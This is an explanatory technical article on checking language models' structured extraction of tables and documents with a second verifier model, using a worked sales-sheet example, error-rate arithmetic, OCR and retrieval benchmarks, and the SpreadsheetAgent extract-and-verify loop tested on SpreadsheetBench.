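# Checking an AI system's structured extraction with a second model

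## What is extracted, and what a second model can check

Structured extraction converts a document, spreadsheet, image or passage of text into a fixed form, such as a table or a list of named values, that software can store, search and calculate with. Companies use it on invoices, insurance claims and financial filings, hospitals on clinical notes, and medical researchers on published trials. Large language models now do much of this work, which people used to do by hand.

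Once the fixed form exists, people and programs tend to work from it instead of the original. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) turned about 330,000 Italian tax-court judgments into XML records (XML is a text format with labelled parts) for uses such as precedent search and maps of which decisions cite which laws. A citation that the model made up would appear in such a map as if it were real, so their pipeline compares each legal reference in a record with the references that a separate program finds in the judgment, and deletes any without a match. A second AI model can attempt a broader check of an extraction against its source, one that also covers table layout, handwriting and meaning.

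The number of errors a second model could catch depends heavily on the material. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *ExtractBench Pro* that many extraction systems now score above 95% on most existing benchmarks. They built 100 synthetic documents to be hard, with custom terminology, diagrams and rules of interpretation printed in the document itself. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5.5, extracted 61 of them without an error. The authors work for LlamaIndex, whose own extraction product was also tested and got 56 entirely right. Getting a whole document right is demanding, since the documents average more than 1,400 values each, but it is what matters to someone who wants to use the output without correcting it.

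### A sales sheet and its record

The small sheet below has most of the features that cause trouble. It gives a furniture company's sales for two quarters.

| | Q1 | | Q2 | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Product** | **Online** | **Shops** | **Online** | **Shops** | **Total** |
| Desks | 120 | 200 | 140 | 180 | 640 |
| Chairs | 90 | 150 | ~~80~~ 60 | 160 | 460 |
| Lamps | 40 | 70 | 30 | | 140 |
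| Total | 250 | 420 | 230 | 340 | 1,240 |

*Footnote: amounts in thousands of euros.*

The header has two levels, with the quarter above the sales channel. "Q1" and "Q2" are each in a merged cell spanning two columns. In the chairs row, someone has struck out 80 and written 60 beside it, and the totals use 60. The cell for lamps sold in shops in Q2 is blank.

The sheet is the *source*. A *region* is any part of it that a model can look at separately, such as the chairs row or the two columns under Q2. The *extractor* is the model that reads the sheet and produces the *structured representation*, in this case a record with twelve entries, one for each combination of product, quarter and channel. The entry for chairs sold online in Q2 looks like this:

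`{"product": "Chairs", "quarter": "Q2", "channel": "Online", "amount_eur": 60000}`

A *field* is one slot of the structured representation together with its value. The discussion below counts only the twelve amount fields. Eleven hold numbers, and the one for lamps in shops in Q2 holds null, the marker for "no value". The record leaves out the totals, which a program can calculate.

A *schema* sets out the record's form in advance. In *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), an earlier LlamaIndex benchmark, the schema gives each field a name, a type and a description in ordinary language, and the extractor must return null wherever the document has no answer. The *verifier* is the model that receives both the sheet and the record and judges whether they match. The *downstream task* is whatever someone then computes or answers from the record. For the sales sheet, the task is to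 answer whether online sales rose or fell between the quarters. The correct record shows a fall from €250,000 to €230,000.

### Kinds of extraction error

Six things can go wrong between the sheet and the record.

| Kind of error | Example on the sales sheet |
|---|---|
| Omitted row | The record has no amounts for lamps |
| Wrong value | Desks, Q1, shops: 260,000 instead of 200,000 |
| Right value under the wrong header | The 200,000 for desks in Q1 shops appears under Q2 |
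| Lost formatting that carried meaning | Chairs, Q2, online: 80,000, because the strikethrough disappeared |
| Wrong unit | Desks, Q1, online: 120 euros, because the extractor ignored the footnote |
| Invented value | Lamps, Q2, shops: 50,000, where the sheet is blank |

Header errors are typical of tables. ExtractBench points out that an extractor can read each value in a complex table correctly and still assemble the table wrongly, and it expects this with merged headers, among other layouts. For example, if the extractor takes "Q1" to cover only the first column beneath it, the three amounts in the next column are recorded without a quarter. Every number in the record still appears on the sheet, so a check that only searches for the numbers will pass them all.

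Some differences between source and record are harmless, so *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades errors by consequence. In its example, writing 1,250 as 1250 should carry no penalty, while writing it as 1,350 is a serious error. Scores that measure overall similarity miss this difference because one wrong digit barely changes the average for a long page. The benchmark requires a single critical error to lower the score by at least ten points out of 100. For formatting, which includes strikethrough that changes meaning, its metric applied the required penalty in 96% of critical cases, compared with 5% for the formatting metric in the previous version. Someone who measures an extractor with a similarity score may therefore miss the struck-out 80.

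The mix of errors varies considerably between kinds of source, and can vary between datasets even with the same extractor. Clinicians who checked *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset drawn from hospital discharge summaries, found mostly omissions (231) and incorrect attributes such as a wrong dosage or category (157). When *ArticleMiner* (2026), a system that extracts data from scientific papers, used Anthropic's Sonnet model, omissions made up 92.1% of its 1,721 errors on one dataset, while unsupported extra values made up 57.0% and 59.9% of its errors on two others. A verifier that checked only the extracted values would have missed nearly all the errors on the first *ArticleMiner* dataset.

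Counting errors is complicated because one mistake can spoil many fields. Xiao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Correction*, collected 916 difficult real-world tables and gave each a single label. When a missing cell meant its text was missing too, they recorded one structural error and no text error. On the sales sheet, an extractor that ignores the footnote gets eleven amounts wrong, and one correction fixes them all.

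### Valid records and faithful records

A record is *valid* if it fits its schema and *faithful* if it matches the source. Software can test validity without looking at the source, so the test takes little compute but is limited in what it can find. The 80,000 for chairs, the 120 euros and the invented 50,000 all pass because each is a number in a field that requires a number. A schema that requires all twelve entries would catch a missing lamps row, but an extractor could satisfy it by filling the row with nulls. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes "structural validity" from "task-specific correctness", because validation can reject a malformed value but cannot prove that a well-formed one is right.

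*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 21 models produced valid output and how often the values in it were correct. GPT-5.4, which came first overall, produced valid output 99.3% of the time but the exact expected value for only 79.8% of fields. The best score for any model was 83.0% on text and 67.2% on images, even though every model received the images as text transcripts and didn't have to read the images themselves. Some of the shortfall is a matter of wording, because "United States" counted as wrong where the answer key had "American". *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the LlamaIndex benchmark of the same name, allowed for such variation and still found a document type on which 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed. Newer extractors do better than the models in these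 two tests, but a schema still can't show whether a value is correct, because it contains no information about what the source document says.

Checking the arithmetic can catch more errors. If a program adds up the chairs row, the wrong 80,000 shows up as a mismatch, because the sum is 480 thousand and the printed total is 460 thousand. But if all eleven amounts are a thousand times too small, they still match the printed totals when the program also reads those without the footnote. Every row total also stays correct if the extractor swaps the labels Q1 and Q2 throughout. Finding these errors requires going back to the source.

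### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A verifier can accept a wrong value or flag a right one. In a made-up example, an extractor processes 100 sheets like the one above, with 1,200 fields in total, and gets 60 fields wrong. A verifier then judges each field.

| | Value is wrong | Value is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier flags it | 45 | 57 | 102 |
| Verifier accepts it | 15 | 1,083 | 1,098 |
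| Total | 60 | 1,140 | 1,200 |

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong values that the verifier passes as right, here 15 out of 60, or 25%. The *false rejection rate* is the share of right values that it flags as wrong, here 57 out of 1,140, or 5%. Each rate uses a different column total as its denominator, and confusing the two makes it easy to misjudge a verifier. Even with a false rejection rate of 5%, more than half of the 102 flags fall on values that needed no correction, because right values greatly outnumber wrong ones.

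A single accuracy figure hides both error rates. The verifier in the table gives the correct verdict on 1,128 fields, or 94%. A program that accepts every field is correct on 1,140, or 95%, but catches no errors. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives the general reason for preferring a pair of rates, which is that an overall error rate depends on how common the errors are and the pair does not. The paper uses sensitivity and specificity, the complements of the two rates above. If a better extractor leaves only 12 wrong values in the 1,200, a verifier with unchanged rates catches 9 of them and flags about 59 correct values.

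Omissions fit into this table only where the schema has a fixed field for the missing value. When the lamps row is missing from the sales record, four fields are null. Three of those nulls are wrong, and the fourth, for shops in Q2, happens to be right. A list of diagnoses from a clinical note has no fixed fields, so if the extractor leaves out a diagnosis, the verifier has nothing to accept or reject. Anyone measuring the verifier therefore has to count missed omissions separately.

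### Whether checking is easier than extracting

People usually justify using a verifier on the grounds that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Real-World Spreadsheet Understanding with Multi-Agent Multi-Format Reasoning*, give this reason for the verification module in their spreadsheet system, SpreadsheetAgent. The idea is somewhat intuitive, because the extractor has to find every amount on the sheet, work out which quarter and channel each belongs to, and apply the footnote. The verifier starts with a specific claim, for example that online chair sales in Q2 came to €60,000, and can go straight to one cell and its headers.

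An early system built on this premise used the same model for both jobs. Gero, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 extract items such as diagnoses from clinical text and then check their own lists in three steps. The model looked for missing items, quoted the passage that supported each item, and removed any item its quotation did not support. In the paper's example, the first step adds liver fibrosis to the list, the second quotes a sentence that rules it out, and the third deletes it. Checking raised F1 by an average of 0.056. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of listed items that are right) with recall (the share of real items that made the list). On medication names, the search for missing items raised recall from 0.928 to 0.946 but cut precision from 0.929 to 0.881,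 so on its own it left F1 lower than no checking. All the steps together gave an F1 of 0.935, compared with 0.929 for the unchecked list.

The premise looks weakest when the hard part is reading the source. Suppose the company has only a photograph of the sales sheet, and the corrected figure in the chairs row is a smudge that could be 60 or 80. To check the extractor's 80, the verifier has to read the same blurred cell with no better odds of getting it right, and seeing the 80 first may bias it toward agreeing. Evidence from elsewhere would help, and here the row total of 460 settles which figure is correct. Omissions are a different problem, because a verifier can rule them out only by going through the source about as thoroughly as the extractor did. And if an earlier step has converted the spreadsheet to plain text, the strikethrough is lost before either model receives the text.

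People who copy data for a living have long guarded against errors mostly by doing the work twice. In double data entry, two people key the same form independently and a third resolves the differences. Garza and colleagues pooled published error rates from clinical research and found errors in 0.14% of fields with double entry and 0.29% with single entry, though few of the underlying studies were controlled. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to different methods and found that checking entries by eye left far more errors than double entry and was not significantly better than no check. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, confirmed the advantage of double entry with 412 students, and noticed that when it failed, the students had made the two entries match each other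 rather than the original sheet. Systematic reviews, which pool the results of many published studies, commonly use duplicate extraction in a similar way. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found only one study, of 30 trials, that compared two independent extractors with one extractor and a checker. The independent pair made fewer errors, a difference of 21.7%, and took 49 minutes longer on average. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, have since tried duplicate extraction with two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which each extract the same 48 fields from every study.

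## How an extraction error reaches the final answer

An extraction error does harm when it changes the results of the downstream task, which a person or program works out from the structured representation. This is called *error propagation*. Some errors don't affect the results and others make the final answer wrong, so the number of wrong fields is only a rough measure of the harm.

### Three errors in the sales sheet

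Suppose someone uses the furniture company's record to answer three questions: whether online sales rose or fell between the quarters, how much the shops sold in Q1, and how much the company sold altogether. The table shows the answers from a correct record and from three faulty ones. Sales are in thousands of euros, and wrong answers are in bold.

| Record | Wrong amounts | Online sales, Q1 to Q2 | Shop sales, Q1 | All sales |
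|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | Fell, 250 to 230 | 420 | 1,240 |
| Desks, Q1, shops: 260 instead of 200 | 1 | Fell, 250 to 230 | **480** | **1,300** |
| Labels Q1 and Q2 swapped | 12 | **Rose, 230 to 250** | **340** | 1,240 |
| Chairs, Q2, online: 80 instead of 60 | 1 | **Unchanged at 250** | 420 | **1,260** |

The wrong digit adds 60 to any sum that includes the desks sold in shops in Q1, but doesn't affect any other answer. A header applies to every cell beneath it, so swapping the two quarter labels puts all twelve entries in the wrong quarter and makes a fall look like a rise. In the last row, the extractor dropped the strikethrough and recorded the withdrawn 80 as current, which is enough to hide the fall in online sales.

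Whether an error matters therefore depends on the question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues define this precisely in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026). If E is the set of wrong cells and D(Q) is the set of cells whose values can affect the answer to question Q, the *critical* cells are those in both sets, C = E ∩ D(Q). For the question about online sales, D(Q) contains the six online amounts, so the wrong figure for chairs is critical but the wrong figure for desks isn't. A company often extracts a record before it knows what people will ask, but almost any question about quarters depends on the quarter labels, which is a reason to check them early.

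Even a critical error can leave the answer right. If the question is whether desks outsold lamps, a wrong digit that raises desk sales from 640 to 700 doesn't change the answer, because lamp sales are only 140. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (2025) reports a manual check of 30 deceptive charts in which the model sometimes extracted the wrong table but still answered correctly.

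### Why the number of wrong characters predicts damage poorly

Developers often score optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns page images into text, by its character error rate. This is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text. On the sales sheet, reading 200 as 260 counts as one wrong character, and swapping the quarters counts as two. Losing the strikethrough doesn't raise the rate, because "80 60" contains every character in the cell.

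*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian et al., 2026) gives a legal example. A contract sets a delivery deadline of 60 days and a penalty of $2,000 a day. The earlier terms, 90 days and $5,000, are struck out. The OCR output keeps all the words but omits the strikethrough, so the clause appears to give two deadlines and two penalties. The language model used to answer questions about the clause failed to identify which terms applied, and its answer attributed the conflict to drafting errors in the contract.

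The location of a wrong character also matters. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of OCR on historical Uruguayan documents, cites earlier research that found errors in key names make documents disproportionately harder to find and organize. A search for a person can miss a file because one letter of the surname is wrong, while the same mistake in a common word may not affect any search.

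A model can also have a high average score but get far fewer records completely right. In *Geoparsing* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested models on listing each geometry diagram's points, lines, circles and the relations between them in a formal language. On plane geometry, Gemini-3-Flash scored 93.8 out of 100 across these elements but got only 63.9% of whole diagrams right. This matters because someone solving a geometry problem may need every element to be correct. Some gap is unavoidable. If a description has ten elements and each has an independent 95% chance of being correct, all ten are correct only about 60% of the time.

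### InduOCRBench

InduOCRBench, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, provides the fullest comparison of recognition scores with answers. It tests retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The researchers sampled 10,000 documents from industrial workflows and selected 570, totaling 3,402 pages, to cover 11 difficult document types. Human annotators corrected a reference transcript of each document, including its table structure and formatting.

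Ten OCR systems, all from 2025 or earlier, then transcribed the documents. They included specialized tools such as PaddleOCR-VL and general models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The remaining steps were the same for every system. A program cut the text into chunks of at most 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a search model picked 100 candidate chunks for each question, and a second model narrowed these to ten. GPT-5 then wrote the answer, and another model graded it. Any difference in answers between two OCR systems should therefore come from their transcripts.

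The table gives average results for nine of the document types, in percent.

| Document type | Recognition score | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different fonts | 97.2 | 97.5 |
| Visually styled text | 82.9 | 52.8 |
| Watermarked pages | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| Very high resolution | 78.8 | 85.2 |
| Complex backgrounds | 77.4 | 88.7 |
| Historical books | 42.8 | 50.2 |
| Tables running across pages | 40.7 | 63.8 |
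| Very wide pages | 28.1 | 49.1 |
| Very long pages | 23.6 | 42.6 |

Styled text and watermarked pages have nearly the same recognition score, but their answer accuracy differs by 37 points. Sun and colleagues explain that a watermark spoils scattered characters but leaves the order and structure of the page intact, so a language model can often guess the damaged word from its neighbours. By contrast, when an OCR system drops a strikethrough or a colour, nothing in the text shows that anything is missing. Historical books are hard because many have vertical text in an unusual reading order, and a system that follows the wrong order can scramble whole sentences, leaving little context to work from.

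The gaps between the two columns need careful interpretation because the recognition score compares a transcript with the reference, while answer accuracy counts correct answers. Some questions about watermarked pages may never have involved a damaged character, in which case the model had nothing to repair. GPT-5 wrote the questions for most document types, but people wrote the ones for styled text and made them refer to the styling, for example by asking about underlined or red passages. The 30-point gap is therefore the loss when the answer depends on formatting, and it is probably much larger than the average loss across all documents that contain formatting.

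Context is also likely to help less with catching errors once the text has become a structured record. A model that reads the whole sales sheet can tell from the printed row total that the 80 is wrong, but the record leaves out the totals.

### Missing the passage and misreading it

An OCR error can lead to a wrong answer in two ways. The search may miss the passage that holds the evidence, or it may find the passage but the language model may draw the wrong conclusion from the damaged text. To distinguish these failures, Sun and colleagues compared PaddleOCR-VL's transcripts with the reference transcripts on how much of the needed evidence the search found and how often the answer was right.

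On very wide and very long pages, the evidence found and answer accuracy both fell by 20 to 22 points, so most of the loss there seems to happen in the search. On styled text, the evidence found fell by only 10.6 points, but answer accuracy fell by 41.2. The search could still find the contract clause because its words were all there, but the model couldn't tell which terms were in force. Both problems affected pages with several columns, where the two measures fell by 19.6 and 32.0 points, and tables running across pages, where they fell by 11.1 and 22.0.

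If the search is failing, a verifier has to find missing or scrambled content. If the search works but the answers are still wrong, it has to compare formatting and meaning as well as words.

Showing GPT-5 the retrieved page images instead of the text raised its accuracy on styled text from 40.3% to 51.6%, but lowered its average across all document types from 73.5% to 52.9%. The images helped when the answer depended on formatting, and in other cases GPT-5 did much better with text, even imperfect text.

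### How good the answers are with perfect text

Sun and colleagues also report that perfect extraction gives 100% answer accuracy on every document type, and they treat this as the upper limit for any OCR system. A later test in the same paper contradicts the 100% figure, because GPT-5 averaged 89.76% accuracy when it answered from passages of the reference text.

The lower figure fits the rest of the paper better. Elsewhere the researchers put the average loss from OCR errors at 16.22 points, exactly the difference between 89.76% and the 73.54% that GPT-5 scored with OCR text. If perfect text gave 100%, the loss would be over 26 points. Perhaps the 100% comes from rescaling the scores, or from keeping only questions that the pipeline could answer with perfect text, but the researchers don't explain it. With OCR text, about 26 of every 100 answers were wrong. If the lower figure is right,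 perfect text would have fixed about 16 of them on balance, and the other ten would have stayed wrong however well someone checked the transcripts.

OHRBench, an earlier benchmark described in *OCR Hinders RAG* (December 2024), made a similar comparison. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues wrote 8,498 questions about 1,261 PDF documents and compared answers based on OCR output with answers based on corrected text. With the best OCR system, the F1 score of the answers fell from 36.1 to 31.1 out of 100, a loss of 14%. The models of the time did poorly even with correct text, so the loss is more informative than the scores.

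OHRBench also gave early evidence that textual similarity is an unreliable guide to a transcript's usefulness. The OCR tool MinerU produced transcripts closer to the correct text than Marker's, with an edit distance of 0.24 compared with 0.28 (lower is better). Yet searches found more of the needed evidence in Marker's transcripts, scoring 56.6 compared with 50.1. Larger language models coped better with faulty text, especially when the faults were superficial. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 answered correctly despite an OCR error on a larger share of questions than a version a tenth of its size. The gap was 9.4 percentage points when the errors affected only formatting commands such as spacing, and 3.5 when they changed the meaning.

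### Replacing the extraction with a correct one

Anyone considering a verifier can measure in advance how much it could help. They run the downstream task once with the extractor's output and once with a correct version made by people, and keep everything else the same:

maximum gain = accuracy with the correct representation − accuracy with the extracted one

A perfect verifier, followed by perfect corrections, would give the downstream model that correct version, so the difference is the most that any verifier could recover. A real verifier will recover less because it misses some errors and flags some correct values. Fixing answers that are still wrong with the correct version requires a better downstream model or a better question.

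The most that correcting an extraction can improve final accuracy varies widely between tasks. In *Lost in Perception* (2026), Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues had five models describe physics and geometry diagrams in words, then solve each problem from the description alone. When people wrote the descriptions instead, average accuracy on Geometry3K, a set of school-level problems, rose from 42.1% to 73.2%. On competition problems from OlympiadBench it fell from 33.9% to 32.4%, so correcting the descriptions would not have helped. Results on the three physics sets ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 6.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the stronger models, did worse on geometry with the human descriptions (67.0%) than with its own (71.4%). This may be partly noise, since the two geometry sets had only 452 problems in total, or the human descriptions may have left out useful details that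 the model's own included.

An imperfect extraction can still help. Wang and colleagues gave models the original problem along with the output of their own diagram parser, which gets 72.8% of plane diagrams entirely right. On Geometry3K, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, from 50.1% to 60.2%. GPT-5.2 improved less, from 84.5% to 86.4%.

For tables, the gain depends on the type of question. Hamdi, Tamasna and Paquet collected 2,000 images of tables from French dental estimates for *DenTab* (2026), and had models answer questions first from the image and then from a correct HTML version. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, rose from 73.2% to 83.4%. On questions that only required looking up a value, it rose from 82.9% to 97.2%. On questions that required calculating the difference between two totals, it rose only from 48.5% to 55.1%, because the model still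 made arithmetic mistakes.

Hamdi and colleagues then had a program do the arithmetic on the tables, which makes the effect of extraction errors easier to see. With tables the model had extracted from the images, 82.9% of the simple sums were right, compared with 95.9% with correct tables. A company that lets its language model add up columns might therefore see little benefit from a verifier until a program does the sums instead. Other table questions are hard for reasons other than arithmetic. In *VELD-QA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, nine models scored 24.6 points lower on table questions that required comparison than on descriptive ones, and 28.2 points lower on those that required analysis. Similar gaps remained when the models received the correct pages.

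A verifier can recover less accuracy when the extractor is stronger. In *MERIT* (2026), Jiang, Fan and colleagues connected two image readers to the same language model and tested them on FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables. The model answered 57.8% of the questions correctly with the weaker reader and 72.2% with the stronger one. When the researchers supplied the correct facts, the two systems scored 79.8% and 79.6%, so the possible gain was 22.0 points with the weaker reader and 7.4 with the stronger one. Both figures probably overstate what a verifier could add, because the researchers supplied only the facts relevant to each question, so the model also didn't have to find them.

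### Choosing the right starting point

The test can also mislead when it starts from the image. The MERIT comparison and the first DenTab comparison both started there, so their gains come both from removing reading errors and from giving the model text to reason from instead of a picture. Lau, Nguyen and Low separated these two effects in *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026). They printed 500 mathematics problems as plain black text on a white background and gave them to models in three forms. The table gives accuracy in percent.

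| Model | Image | Model's own transcript | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 37.3 | 44.7 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9 | 52.9 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.9 | 76.4 | 75.5 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B does as well from its own transcript (middle column) as from the original. The 11-point gap between the first and last columns is therefore not due to reading errors, and a verifier built to fix them would recover none of it. Most of the mistakes come from reasoning badly about an image that the model can read. Qwen3-VL-8B had correctly transcribed 133 of the 144 problems it got wrong from the image.

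These pages were very easy to read, and a blurred invoice would give a different result. But the gap between images and text persists in newer models. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini-3.6-Flash scored 82.0% from text and 77.8% from images of the same text. A comparison to find out what a verifier could add should start from the structured representation the extractor actually produces.

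### Finding errors without fixing them

The maximum gain assumes that someone finds and corrects every error. Zhang, Fan and colleagues tested how much of the gain comes from finding errors alone. They took 154 questions about tables, most of which contained planted faults such as missing or impossible values. They gave each table to three models in three versions: with the faults unmarked, marked, or repaired. To repair a table, they replaced faulty values that they could work out from the rest of it and removed rows that nobody could fix.

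| Accuracy (%) | Faulty | Marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, answering directly | 18.8 | 22.7 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini, running code | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |
| Qwen Plus, running code | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, running code | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |

Marking the faults improved accuracy by 8 to 11 points when the models could run code, and even these gains were statistically uncertain. Repairing the faults added another 39 to 59 points. The ability to run code also made a large difference. On the same tables and questions, GPT-5 Mini's maximum gain was 50.0 points with code and 18.2 without it.

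The models in this experiment had only the faulty table, so they had to either infer each missing or wrong value or leave out its row. A verifier of extracted data also has the source. When it flags the 80 for chairs, it can return to the sheet, see that the 80 is crossed out and replace it with the 60.

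## A complete checking loop for spreadsheets

Ren and colleagues built SpreadsheetAgent on the idea that checking is easier than extracting. The system writes a description of a spreadsheet, checks it against the sheet, corrects it and repeats. In their published results with and without the check, the check improved the final answers a little, but the description itself helped much more.

The system works in two stages. First, a group of models writes a description of the spreadsheet's layout. Then another model, the solver, uses this description and the user's request to write Python code that carries out the request. The first stage doesn't use the request, so the solver can reuse one description for many requests about the same file.

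### What the sketch contains

Ren and colleagues call the description a structural sketch. The extractor writes it in YAML, a text format that shows nesting by indentation. For each table on a sheet, the sketch gives the table's cell range, the smaller range that holds data, any notes, and the headers with the cells each one spans. A header can contain other headers. For example, "Q1" can contain "Online" and "Shops". The sketch also gives the type, unit and format of the data under each header.

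The sketch doesn't list the amounts. The solver's code reads those from the file, so the sketch stays short even for a sheet with thousands of rows. Unlike the twelve-entry sales record used earlier, the sketch has no sales figures for the verifiers to compare with the cells, but they can still catch a missing unit or a header that covers the wrong columns. They finish before the solver starts, so they can't catch mistakes in its code.

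The extractor builds the sketch piece by piece, because the researchers limited each round to 4,000 tokens of context and a large sheet wouldn't fit. It has three tools:

- It can run Python on the file to get exact values.
- It can have a range of cells converted to an image, and ask a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) a question about it. The image keeps colours and borders.
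- It can have a range converted to LaTeX, a typesetting language, and ask a language model about that. LaTeX has to state explicitly how many columns a merged header covers.

### The two verifiers

Once the extractor has a draft, one verifier checks it using images and another using LaTeX. Each receives the draft, the file's location and the range of cells in use. The prompt tells it to look for wrong ranges, missing or extra rows and columns, incorrect headers and inconsistent formatting. It returns "true" or "false" for the whole sketch, with a list of issues if the answer is false. The loop runs as follows:

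1. The extractor examines parts of the sheet and writes a sketch.
2. The image verifier chooses ranges to look at and gives its verdict.
3. The LaTeX verifier does the same, whatever the image verifier decided.
4. If both pass the sketch, it becomes final and the loop ends.
5. If either rejects it, the extractor receives the issues from both and writes a new sketch, unless the loop has reached its limit.

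The published algorithm starts with an empty final sketch and fills it only when both verifiers pass a draft. Read literally, this rule gives no sketch to a spreadsheet that reaches the limit without a passing draft, even if the last draft was nearly right. The code may handle this differently, but anyone copying the design has to decide what the solver should receive in that case.

The extractor and the LaTeX verifier use the same language model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, so in part of the check a model reviews its own work. Any independence there has to come from the verifier starting fresh, answering a different question and seeing a different view of the sheet. The view may not be new, though, because the extractor can request the same range in LaTeX while writing the draft. The image verifier uses a different model, GLM-4.5V, but the extractor's image tool uses it too. If GLM-4.5V misreads a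 shaded cell during extraction, it could easily make the same mistake during the check.

The verifiers also decide where to look. Ren and colleagues say the verifiers concentrate on uncertain or structurally complex regions, but the prompt gives no rule for finding these, and the sketch has no place for the extractor to note what it was unsure about. The researchers don't report which regions the verifiers chose or how much of each sheet they covered, and they leave better region selection to future work.

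### One round on the sales sheet

Suppose the sales sheet occupies cells A1 to F7. The quarters are in row 1, the channels in row 2, the three products in rows 3 to 5, the totals in row 6 and the footnote in row 7. In this made-up run, the extractor's first draft includes the following:

```yaml
table_range: A1:F6
data_range: B3:F6
notes: []
column_header:
  node_1:
    value: Q1
    start_index: B1
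    end_index: B1
data_properties:
  Online:
    type: number
    unit: euros
```

The draft has three faults. It treats Q1 as covering only column B, so the shop sales in column C belong to no quarter. It gives the unit as euros instead of thousands of euros, the unit given in the footnote. It also has no note that cell D4 (online chair sales in Q2) shows a struck-out 80 beside the 60.

The image verifier requests a picture of the whole sheet, detects the footnote and the strikethrough, and rejects the draft. The LaTeX verifier requests only the two header rows. It finds `\multicolumn{2}{c}{Q1}`, which makes "Q1" span two columns, and rejects the draft because the sketch puts "Q1" in only one. The extractor receives all three issues and writes a second draft, in which Q1 runs from B1 to C1, the unit is thousands of euros, and a note explains that 60 replaces 80 in D4. Both verifiers pass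 this draft.

The solver now has enough information to work out whether online sales rose or fell, including which columns to add up. It needs the note about D4 because Python would probably read that cell as the text "80 60", which doesn't show which figure is current.

The result depends on the choice of ranges. If the image verifier had looked only at the header rows because they are the most complex part of the sheet, neither verifier would have seen D4 or the footnote. The extractor would have fixed the Q1 header, and both verifiers would then have passed a sketch with the wrong unit and no mention of the strikethrough.

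### A verdict from a real spreadsheet

Ren and colleagues print one of the system's verdicts in full. The spreadsheet lists periods of leave taken by four employees. A small summary area to the right of the list, for the user to fill in, has the employees' names in column L and the types of leave in the columns after it. The verifier rejected the sketch and listed five issues, which readers can compare with the sketch the paper prints for the same sheet.

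| Issue the verifier raised | Assessment |
|---|---|
| The main table's range runs to row 194, but the data end earlier | A fault in the sketch, if the verifier is right about the data |
| The summary area's range includes column L, which contains names | Not a fault, because the extractor's instructions say that a table's range includes its headers |
| The summary area overlaps the main table | A fault in the sketch, which gives the main table a range that includes the summary area |
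| Column M contains employee names, so data may be misplaced | A complaint about the sheet, and inconsistent with the second issue, which puts the names in column L |
| A note in row 3 asks for a formula, so the setup is incomplete | A complaint about the sheet, where the user had typed the question |

The extractor could correct at most two of the five issues. This is only one example, but it points to a weakness in the design. The extractor can't change the spreadsheet, so if the verifier keeps flagging problems in the sheet itself, the loop will run until it reaches the limit. One wrongly flagged issue is also enough to reject a correct sketch, because the verdict covers the whole sketch.

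### SpreadsheetBench

Ren and colleagues tested the system mainly on *SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from 912 questions on Excel forums and blogs. The model has to write code that edits the user's spreadsheet. Some tasks change a few cells (cell-level) and others change a whole sheet (sheet-level). For most questions, annotators made two more versions of the spreadsheet with altered data, so code that works only on the original data will fail. The spreadsheets are useful for testing how a system handles layout, since 35.7% contain several tables and 42.7% have tables with nested, incomplete or missing headers.

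There are two ways to score the answers. The *soft score* gives partial credit for each version of the spreadsheet that the code handles correctly. The *hard score* counts a question as correct only if the code handles every version correctly.

SpreadsheetAgent raised the soft score of all five solvers that Ren and colleagues tried. The gain ranged from 6.0 points for Qwen3-30B, the weakest solver, to 11.0 points for Qwen3-Coder-480B, which rose from 30.63% to 41.67%. The human score was 71.33%.

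Scores have since risen a long way. In June 2026 the leaderboard run by Ma and colleagues showed a top score of 70.48% on the full set, which Google reports for Gemini in its Sheets program. Later that month the agent in the Chinese office suite WPS reached 73.46%, according to the news report *WPS AI表格Agent登顶国际榜单,首次超越人类专家水平* (新浪网, 2026), which calls it the first to beat human experts. Some companies advertise scores above 90%, but these are for a separate "verified" set of 400 tasks. Sigurðarson's *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (2026) reports 91.25% on that set for an agent that uses Claude Sonnet. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* reports a score that includes an adjustment, made after the company proposed 21 corrections to the benchmark and its maintainers agreed on four cases.

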